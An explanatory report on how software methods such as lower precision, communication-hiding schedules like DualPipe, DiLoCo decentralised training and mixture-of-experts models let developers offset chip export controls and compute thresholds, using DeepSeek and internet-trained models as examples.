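# Software Workarounds for Compute Limits: Training and Running Capable AI Models on Weaker Chips

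## Compute limits and the quantities that software can change

Computing power, or compute, is the arithmetic that chips perform to build or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Governments have started to limit it. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies may buy, and the European Union attaches legal duties to AI models whose training took more than a set number of operations. Developers can offset part of such a limit with software. They can use more of a weak chip's capacity, find methods that need fewer operations, store numbers in fewer bits, or start from a model that someone else has already trained. The effect of a hardware limit depends on how much these methods save and whether they save the resource that the limit makes scarce.

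### Why chips became a lever of policy

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for governing AI through compute. An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and once someone has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, however, are physical objects that an inspector can count, and while one company is using a chip, nobody else can.

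AI chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip commonly used as a yardstick, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Few firms make these chips, and Sastry and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. These market figures date from 2020 to 2023, so they describe the period when the first controls took shape better than the present. The same paper lists algorithmic progress among the things that could make controls on compute less effective.

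Governments limit compute at three points.

- **Purchase limits** restrict the chips an actor may buy. In October 2022 the US barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. NVIDIA answered with the H800, a chip that stayed just inside the rules, and Washington banned that one as well a year later, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts.
- **Rental limits** restrict the computing power an actor may use remotely, in someone else's data centre. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the gap that existed before: foreign users could reach, over a network, computing power based on US technology. A US rule of November 2026 now demands a licence above a certain capacity, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates, relaying TechCrunch,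 with about 750 H100s.
- **Operations thresholds** attach duties to a model by the amount of arithmetic that went into training it. In the EU, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), regulators presume that a model is general-purpose above 10^23 operations and that it carries systemic risk above 10^25. A threshold of this sort forbids nothing; a developer may cross it and then has obligations.

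### Training, inference and the cost of a token

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the parameters. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, repeatedly measuring how badly it predicts each next token and adjusting the parameters slightly. Inference is running the trained model to produce output.

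Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Much AI work uses 16 bits, often in the BF16 format, and developers increasingly use 8 (FP8) or fewer. Lower-precision numbers take up less memory, and many chips process them faster, but using them may reduce accuracy.

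A simple estimate links a model's size to the cost of training it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more, which gives the factor of 6. The formula counts only active parameters because some models use only part of their parameters for any one token. For example, training a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters, all of them active, on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than an eight-hundredth of the lower EU threshold.

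Figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek allow a rough check of the rule. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model at 2,448 billion operations per token, or 6.0 per parameter. For DeepSeek-V3, which activates 37 billion parameters, it gives 250 billion operations per token, or 6.8 per active parameter. Two other models in the comparison are at about 5.5 and 7.4. The rule is therefore accurate to within about a quarter, which is enough to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold unless it is close to it. Part of the variation probably comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The rule leaves out this step, which takes more compute as the text gets longer.

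Inference takes little compute per token, and a single answer takes far less than a training run, but popular models answer millions of people, so the total is large. Sastry and colleagues cite Amazon's estimate, made before chatbots had mass audiences, that inference made up 90% of its cloud division's machine-learning workload.

### Four ways for a chip to be weak

A chip's strength depends on at least four properties, and a chip can be poor in one and excellent in another.

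The arithmetic rate is how many operations the chip can perform per second. Memory capacity limits how much of a model fits on the chip. At 16 bits, the 405-billion-parameter Llama takes up 810 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of ten H100s. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip reads its own memory. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which chips exchange data, and it matters because a large model has to run across many chips.

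| Chip | Arithmetic rate (trillion FLOP/s, BF16) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s, both directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| NVIDIA H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 781 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 486 | 96 | 4.0 | 1,680 |

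These are peak figures for the server versions of the chips. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for both the H100 and the H200, but that figure assumes structured sparsity, a fixed pattern of zeros that lets the chip skip half the work. Without sparsity, Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* lists 990 for the H200, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists 989. The H800 row repeats the H100's arithmetic and memory figures because Zhao and colleagues name only two cuts, one to the link speed and one to the rate for 64-bit numbers, which matters little for AI. The H20's arithmetic rate is calculated from RAND's statement that it is 6.7 times lower than the H100's. Its other three figures are commonly reported ones, not datasheet values.

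Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, claims up to 300,000 trillion operations per second for a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, and the table divides that total by 384 to get a per-chip figure. The memory and link figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

In September 2025 Xu promised that the 950DT would have 144 GB of memory and 2 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth, and Epoch AI, a research group, still used the 144 GB figure when it compared Huawei with NVIDIA. The version in Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* has 96 GB and slower links. In the air-cooled server in Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications*, the chip's speed drops further, to about 425 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is slower than the older 910C. It reaches about 919 trillion at 8 bits, a format that Tom's Hardware does not list for the 910C,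 so a developer who wants faster training from the upgrade needs software that can train a model in 8 bits.

The choice of property matters because the H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 at training but slightly faster at generating text for one user. If the invented 1-billion-parameter model trains on a single chip that sustains 40% of its peak rate, training takes three and a half days on an H100 and over three weeks on an H20. When the finished model generates text, the chip must read all the parameters from memory for every token, 2 gigabytes at 16 bits, but does very little arithmetic. Memory bandwidth alone limits the H100 to about 1,700 tokens per second and the H20 to 2,000.

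That advantage shrinks when the chip serves many users together, because it then reads the parameters once for all of them. By the same arithmetic, the H20 reaches its computing limit at around 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at around 295. This estimate ignores the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for each user's text, which the chip must also read. RAND wanted Washington to restrict the H20 too, reasoning that inference was becoming more important to what AI systems can do.

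Interconnect bandwidth can also limit inference speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3, spread over chips that exchange data at 50 GB/s in each direction, could generate at most 67 tokens per second for a user. At 900 GB/s, the maximum would be about 1,200. Both numbers are theoretical, and DeepSeek has not tested the higher one.

### What a limit fixes and what software can raise

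One product ties these quantities together:

effective compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a real workload achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, which lowers utilisation. Multiplying the first four factors gives physical compute, the number of operations performed. Multiplying this by algorithmic efficiency gives the number of operations a stated baseline method would need to reach the same performance. A method with an efficiency of 2 needs half as many operations as the baseline.

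The formula 6 × parameters × tokens estimates the same number of operations from the model's size and training data instead of from the hardware used. EU rules accept either method. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an annex on estimating training compute, and WilmerHale notes that a developer may base its records on the hardware or on the model's architecture.

By the formula, the US rental limit of about 750 H100s allows 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, roughly a quarter of the upper EU threshold of 10^25. The same machines would need about 390 days to reach that threshold. The capacity limit doesn't restrict how long a customer can run them, and better methods let the customer achieve more in the same 90 days.

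A purchase limit affects the first two factors, the number of chips and their peak rate. The number is harder for software to change. An actor can compensate for weak chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a Huawei system with five times as many chips as NVIDIA's rival product, each a third as fast, for almost double the total peak rate. But those chips have to be manufactured, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* reports that Huawei admits it cannot meet domestic demand. Software can still bring into use chips that would otherwise sit idle, for instance because a developer's programs run only on NVIDIA hardware.

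A chip's peak rate is fixed only for a given precision, and a developer who moves from 16 to 8 bits roughly doubles it on an H100 or a 950DT. Utilisation depends entirely on software and system design, but it cannot exceed 100%. A developer who starts at 40% can therefore gain at most a factor of 2.5, and nobody gets all of that. Algorithmic efficiency has no such obvious limit, and improvements in it spread between developers. RAND points out that a better method lets a developer with few chips reproduce an existing capability, and lets a developer with many chips go further than before.

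The factors interact, so gains in each do not simply multiply. Suppose a chip spends 60% of its time on arithmetic and 40% waiting for other chips. Doubling the arithmetic rate shortens only the 60%, so the job runs about 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast. In the formula, the peak rate rises but utilisation falls.

Some savings that help under a chip limit do not help under an operations threshold. Higher utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic shorten a training run but do not change the number of operations it contains. Only a method that needs fewer operations can bring a model below the threshold.

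Many workarounds don't reduce the resources needed for training. Compressing a model to 4 bits per parameter shrinks the memory it occupies, but only after it has been trained. DeepSeek-V3 has an add-on that drafts an extra token ahead and then checks it. Zhao and colleagues credit this with generating text 1.8 times as fast, but it doesn't help a developer who lacks the chips to train such a model. DeepSeek-V3's sparse design does cut the arithmetic in both training and inference, because each token passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. However, all the parameters must be in memory for the model to run, which at 8 bits each requires at least nine H100s or five H200s.

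Training and inference savings are harder to separate for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and the training procedure rewards the good ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and Zhao and colleagues call its speed a critical bottleneck in this kind of training. A technique that speeds up only inference therefore also shortens the training run, and a chip like the H20, which appears far too slow at arithmetic, becomes useful for part of the work.

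## Training when the links between chips are slow

DeepSeek-V3 is far too large to train on one chip. Training needs more memory than running the finished model, because for every parameter the developer must keep a precise master copy, a gradient (the number that sets the next adjustment) and two running averages of past gradients. In the formats that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists, these take 12 bytes per parameter. The model's 671 billion parameters therefore need about 8 terabytes, enough to fill 100 H800s before the model processes any text. Zhao and colleagues measured 273 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. At that rate per chip, a single H800 would need about 300 years to process the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, even with unlimited memory.

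DeepSeek therefore had to divide the work among several chips. Chips that share a model must constantly send data to one another, and the amount depends on how the developer divides the work.

### What crosses the network

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text. At the end of every training step, the groups average their gradients, which keeps the copies identical. This traffic is roughly the size of the model, no matter how much text the groups processed in that step.

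Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. Each chip computes a partial result, and the chips have to add these up several times in every layer before any of them can continue, so the links between them must be very fast.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive block of layers. The groups send each other only the results at the boundaries between blocks, so the traffic is light. But the last group is idle until the first batch reaches it, and the first group runs out of work early. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles.

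Expert parallelism applies to sparse mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3. It puts their sub-networks, called experts, on different chips, so the chips have to send each token to the few experts it uses and send the results back.

DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as a list of about 7,000 numbers. Passing that list across a pipeline boundary at 16 bits per number moves 14 kilobytes. Sending it to eight experts at 8 bits per number and returning the results at 16 bits moves about 170 kilobytes, and this exchange happens in nearly all of the model's 61 layers. Large training runs combine several forms of parallelism and try to put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.

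### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

The fastest link in DeepSeek's servers was NVLink, which connected the eight chips inside each server. NVIDIA had cut its speed from 900 to 400 GB/s to meet US rules. That left 200 GB/s in each direction, of which Zhao and colleagues could use about 160. A separate network called InfiniBand connected the servers to each other at 50 GB/s per chip in each direction, or about 40 in practice. DeepSeek gave every server eight InfiniBand cards to make up for some of the lost NVLink speed.

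DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism in training, though it still uses some in inference, because it would have put the heaviest traffic on the weakened link. This made memory tighter, since tensor parallelism also spreads a layer's parameters and intermediate results over several chips. To save memory, DeepSeek recomputed intermediate results that took little computation instead of storing them, and moved an averaged copy of the parameters into the servers' ordinary memory. It split the model into 16 pipeline stages, spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and added data parallelism.

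Spreading the experts over eight servers created so much traffic that moving the tokens took about as long as the arithmetic. Doing one after the other would have left the chips waiting half the time, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe to do both at once. Training runs each small batch of text forward through the layers to make predictions, then backward to work out the gradients. DualPipe pairs the forward work on one batch with the backward work on another and splits both into pieces: attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' arithmetic, and collecting the results. While one batch's tokens are on the network, the chip does arithmetic for the other. DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the bubbles.

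In the technical report's formulas for idle time, p is the number of stages, F is the time for a forward piece, B is the time for a backward piece, W is the part of B spent computing parameter gradients, and FB is the time for an overlapped forward and backward pair.

- Standard schedule (1F1B): (p − 1)(F + B)
- Earlier improved schedule (ZB1P): (p − 1)(F + B − 2W)
- DualPipe: (p/2 − 1)(FB + B − 3W)

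With 16 stages and invented times of F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and FB = 3, the standard schedule leaves a chip idle for 45 time units, ZB1P for 15 and DualPipe for 14. DualPipe's bubbles are only slightly shorter than ZB1P's in this example, so most of its advantage would have to come from hiding the communication. DeepSeek measured a training step at 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds of bubbles and 14 seconds in the overlapped phase.

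DualPipe requires each chip to hold two copies of its share of the parameters. DeepSeek had enough memory for this because it had spread the experts across so many chips that each held only a few. DualPipe also uses 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for communication during training, and these do no arithmetic for the model.

DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Each expert layer has 256 experts to choose from, 32 on each of eight servers, and sends each token to eight experts. If those experts were on eight different servers, the token would cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek restricted the choice so that a token's experts are on at most four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips. This halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic. Because NVLink is still about 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, a token could reach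 around 13 experts on four servers in the same communication time. DeepSeek dropped the restriction in its *DeepSeek-V4* model (2026) and redesigned how it divides the work.

With these workarounds, the H800s sustained 432 trillion operations per second, which Zhao and colleagues report as 43.7% utilisation. That percentage is somewhat generous because they measured it against the 16-bit peak, while DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation would be about 22%. Neither figure measures how much the slower NVLink reduced training speed, which would require the same run on H100s.

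Better scheduling also couldn't increase the number of chips. DeepSeek's network design could have connected up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over two thousand.

### When arithmetic can hide communication

The DeepSeek-V4 report contains a simple test for whether a link is fast enough. Let C be a chip's peak arithmetic rate and B its bandwidth. Suppose that a piece of work takes V_comp operations and moves V_comm bytes. The arithmetic then takes V_comp / C seconds and the communication takes V_comm / B seconds. The chip can hide the communication completely if it takes no longer than the arithmetic, which means:

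C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm

For one token and one expert, both volumes are easy to count. The token arrives as h numbers. The expert multiplies them by two matrices with h × d entries each, combines the two results, and multiplies the outcome by a third matrix of the same size. Each matrix takes hd multiplications and about as many additions, so the three together take 6hd FLOP. The token travels out at 8 bits (h bytes) and the result travels back at 16 bits (2h bytes), so the traffic is 3h bytes. Then:

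V_comp / V_comm = 6hd / 3h = 2d

The limit depends only on the expert's inner width, d, because the length of the token's list, h, cancels out. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of two versions, d is 3,072, so the limit is 6,144 operations per byte. Each GB/s of bandwidth can therefore support about 6.1 trillion operations per second. In the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, d is 2,048 and the limit is stricter, at 4,096 operations per byte. A model with many small experts is therefore harder to train on slow links than one with a few large experts.

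The table applies the test to the H800, using bandwidth in one direction. The H100 is there for comparison.

| Link | C / B with 16-bit arithmetic | C / B with 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| H800 NVLink, nominal (200 GB/s) | 4,950 | 9,890 |
| H800 NVLink, achieved (160 GB/s) | 6,180 | 12,360 |
| InfiniBand, nominal (50 GB/s) | 19,780 | 39,560 |
| InfiniBand, achieved (40 GB/s) | 24,730 | 49,450 |
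| H100 NVLink, nominal (450 GB/s) | 2,200 | 4,400 |

On InfiniBand the H800 fails at both precisions, by a factor of three to eight. On NVLink at 16 bits it passes at the rated speed but misses by less than 1% at the speed DeepSeek achieved. At 8 bits it fails on NVLink too, while the H100 passes, so for this model the export rules did move the chip from passing to failing.

DeepSeek-V3 still trained well on H800s because the test is strict. It assumes that the chip runs at its peak rate, which no real workload sustains, and it counts only the experts' arithmetic, although DualPipe also hides traffic behind attention. The four-server rule also halves the InfiniBand traffic, which doubles the limit. For DeepSeek-V3's experts, with d = 2,048, the InfiniBand limit rises from 4,096 to 8,192. At the sustained rate of 432 trillion operations per second, C / B is 8,640, close to that limit. This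 fits DeepSeek's statement that communication took about as long as arithmetic, but the comparison is rough because 432 trillion is an average over all the work in a training step.

By the same test, a chip with slower arithmetic needs less bandwidth, so limits on link speed hurt fast chips most. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 781 trillion operations per second and has 392 GB/s of one-way bandwidth, so it needs only about 2,000 operations per byte and passes the test easily. The DeepSeek engineers also advise hardware makers that adding bandwidth beyond the balance point brings diminishing returns.

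For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek also wrote a new program that overlaps communication and arithmetic more finely. It handles the experts in small groups, or waves. While the chip computes one wave, it receives the next wave's tokens and sends out the previous wave's results. DeepSeek compared the program with "strong non-fused baselines", meaning programs that run communication and arithmetic as separate steps. It reports that general inference ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast, and up to 1.96 times as fast where delay matters most, such as when generating attempts for reinforcement learning. These are the company's own measurements of inference, so they don't show how much faster training became. DeepSeek tested the method on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips, and found that running arithmetic, memory and network at full load together makes the chip hit its power limit and slow down.

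### Linking distant data centres

A developer with enough money can use ordinary data parallelism over long distances. Google used it for Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested it with a 340-billion-parameter model on two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes both examples and works out a much larger hypothetical case, in which 23 data centres along 4,800 km of fibre draw a total of 10 gigawatts and train a 72-trillion-parameter model.

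Each training step would take about 4.8 seconds of arithmetic, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for exchanging gradients. A signal needs only 24 milliseconds of that to cross 4,800 km of fibre. The volume of data is a bigger problem than the distance, because neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. In the worst case, the exchanges would add five days to a 100-day run.

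Training DeepSeek-V3 over household internet, with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years if the chips exchanged gradients at every step, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

### Many local steps, one exchange

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, gets around this by exchanging updates much less often. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the algorithm as follows, for M participants:

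1. All participants start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each one trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text. Participant m ends up with parameters θ_m.
3. Each one sends the difference θ − θ_m, which records how far its training has moved the model.
4. The system averages the differences: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m).
5. An "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and takes one step from θ. Everyone restarts from the result.

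If the outer step only subtracted Δ from θ, the result would be the plain average of the participants' models. In the 2023 work, adding momentum, which carries part of earlier outer steps into the current one, gave a much better model.

Suppose participants train a model with 10 billion parameters and upload at 110 megabits per second. One set of 32-bit gradients is 40 gigabytes and takes 48 minutes to upload, so exchanging gradients after each of 100 steps would take about 81 hours. With DiLoCo and H = 100, each participant uploads only once in those 100 steps. At 8 bits per number, that upload is 10 gigabytes and takes 12 minutes. The local steps cut traffic by a factor of 100 and the smaller numbers cut it by another factor of 4, for a total reduction of 400 times.

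The participants still have to send the whole update at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, splits the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times, which also reduces peak traffic. Participants can also keep training while a fragment is on its way.

These methods reduce traffic but require extra arithmetic, because copies that train apart drift in different directions and averaging them wastes some of the work. Using measurements by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 20 participants would need about 1.8 times the compute of a single cluster, and 10,000 would need about 6 times. Nobody has trained a model with 10,000 DiLoCo participants, so the last figure is a naive extrapolation, as Epoch AI acknowledges.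 But it is clear enough that more participants need more compute, so DiLoCo doesn't help a developer stay below a threshold on training operations.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues found a smaller penalty, if any. They compared their new version, with eight participants, to ordinary data parallelism on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the benchmark results were about equal. On a 5-billion-parameter model, the average over text tests was 69.8 against 70.1. Benchmark averages are noisy, and a moderate loss of compute could change them by only a few tenths of a point, so the two findings may not conflict.

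In older methods, every participant waits for the slowest one, and one failure can stop the whole run. Decoupled DiLoCo addresses this with a central program that collects fragments from whichever participants are ready, waits briefly for stragglers if there is time, and gives more weight to participants that have processed more text. It was tested in a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that some chip failed every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight participants spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism in a form that can continue with fewer chips. The real experiments used thousands of chips.

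For developers who can't buy enough new chips, a test on mixed hardware may matter more. The team trained a small model on two types of Google's TPU chips, where the slowest participants were 18% slower than the fastest, and then added further random variation in speed. The system did useful work 84% of the time when all participants had to wait for each other, and 100% of the time with the new method. Model quality stayed about the same. A developer could use this method to add older chips to a run that would otherwise leave them out.

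### The largest runs so far

Prime Intellect, a company that organises decentralised training, used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. At most 14 servers, with 112 H100s in total, took part. Each server trained independently for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates with the others, so it was computing 82% of the time.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a run that they called the largest of its kind in March 2026, in both compute and model size. The run was open to anyone with a server containing at least eight B200s, from the NVIDIA generation after the H100. A scoring system tested whether each participant's updates improved the model and selected which to include. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in an average round.

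The participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges, which cut the data they sent thirtyfold. They also compressed each update by sending only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a further 146-fold reduction. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next update.

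Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, so the servers were computing 94.5% of the time. (This is a share of time, unlike the utilisation figures for DeepSeek, which are shares of peak speed.) The researchers also state that no server used more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those speeds are too low for 70 seconds of communication. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload, and downloading the other 19 updates would take about ten. The times would roughly work if the speeds were in megabytes per second, but then the connections were eight times faster than stated and well beyond what most households have.

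The table compares the decentralised runs with two models of similar size, each trained in a single cluster. Compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. The MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues.

| Model | Training | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 | 1.0 | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
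| Consilience (Nous Research) | Internet | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| K2 (LLM360) | Single cluster | 65 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | Single cluster | 70 | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is a big improvement on the earlier internet runs, and on this exam it slightly beats both centrally trained models. It does worse on other tests, scoring 80.6 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, against 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for Llama 2. After fine-tuning for chat, it solves 64% of a set of school maths problems, while K2 solves 79%. Lidin and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to differences in training data and recipes. But those differences could also explain the good results, and better data could be hiding a loss from the slow links. The comparison shows that a run over the internet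 can produce a model about as good as Llama 2, which dates from 2023, but it can't measure how much the slow links reduce quality.

DiLoCo also requires each participant to have enough memory for a full copy of the model, which is why Covenant-72B needed such expensive servers. Another company, Pluralis Research, uses pipeline parallelism instead, so that volunteers' consumer GPUs can each hold a few layers. This works better as models get wider, because the traffic grows in proportion to the width while the arithmetic grows with its square. Pluralis also compresses the traffic by up to 100 times, and has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network.

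Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Most of the machines only generate attempts at problems and send back text, which is tiny compared with gradients. They can also work with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts and improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated text used four times as much compute as those that trained the model. The company returned to centralised training for the larger INTELLECT-3.

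Epoch AI concluded at the end of 2025 that bandwidth was unlikely to limit decentralised training soon, but it was more doubtful that anyone could gather enough chips. The largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, then the largest known training run. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

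Epoch AI doubts they will continue. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, reached a peak speed that would allow a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, around the level of GPT-4. A network as well funded as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but it would have to pay participants on a similar scale. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

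## Sparse models and compressed attention

Developers have to change the model to reduce the amount of arithmetic in a training run. Better scheduling leaves that amount unchanged, and DiLoCo increases it. DeepSeek relies on two such changes to the model. A mixture of experts uses only a small part of the model for each token, and compressed attention stores less about the text the model has already processed.

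### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

In each layer of a dense model, attention is followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

DeepSeek-V3 has such layers in 58 of its 61 positions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the steps:

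1. The token arrives as a list of numbers, u. Each of the 256 experts has a list of the same length, e_i, which training adjusts. The router computes a score between 0 and 1 for each expert: s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i).
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights g_i that add up to 1.
4. The layer's output is u + shared(u) + Σ g_i × expert_i(u).

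The term shared(u) comes from one more expert, which processes every token. This expert can learn what all tokens need, so the other experts don't each have to.

Routers tend to send a disproportionate share of tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early on also gets more training, becomes more useful and is then sent still more tokens, while others stay nearly untrained. Engineers call this routing collapse. It also wastes hardware, because the chips with heavily used experts are overloaded and the rest sit idle until they finish. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse.

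DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the eight. After every training step, the system slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. Suppose expert A scores 0.60 for a token and expert B scores 0.58, but A's bias has fallen to −0.03 while B's is zero. B then gets the token, and its weight in the output still depends on its original score of 0.58. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty to discourage extreme imbalance within a single text.

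### What sparsity saves in training

Each expert in V3 consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 entries, about 44 million parameters in total. With 256 experts in each of 58 layers, the experts contain 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. A token uses eight of these experts per layer, or 20.4 billion parameters, and the shared experts, attention and other parts bring the active total to 37 billion. The computation per token scales with the active total, but all 671 billion parameters have to stay in memory because the next token may need any of the experts.

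Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 takes about a tenth as many operations per training token as the dense Llama 3.1 405B (250 billion against 2,448 billion). A dense 72-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family takes 394 billion. They also say that sparse models perform as well as dense ones or better. But different companies trained these models on different data, so the tenfold gap doesn't measure what sparsity alone contributes. It also leaves out memory. V3 needs 1.7 times as much memory as Llama at the same precision.

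In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters (0.85 billion active) and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. Its total parameter count overstates its quality, though, because it was about as good as a dense model a third its size. Tian and colleagues also conclude from more than 300 training runs that the advantage grows with sparsity and with the compute budget. Their largest model had 28 billion parameters, so applying the trend to V3 is an extrapolation.

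Sparse models compare less well with dense models of the same total size. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two with equal parameter counts and equal training compute. At 2 billion parameters, the sparse models outperformed the dense ones if they activated between about 15% and 48% of their parameters, and did best near 20%. Much sparser models did worse than the dense ones; DeepSeek-V3, for comparison, activates 5.5%.

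This doesn't mean DeepSeek should have trained a dense model with 671 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained their models on at least 20 tokens per parameter. V3's main training run took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a dense model of that size on only 0.9 trillion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. Training it on 20 per parameter would have taken about 15 times the compute. A developer short of compute has to compare models at equal compute, where sparse models clearly do better. For a developer short of memory, the comparison at equal size matters more, but sparse models may still be better, since *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that they can beat dense ones under a fixed memory limit.

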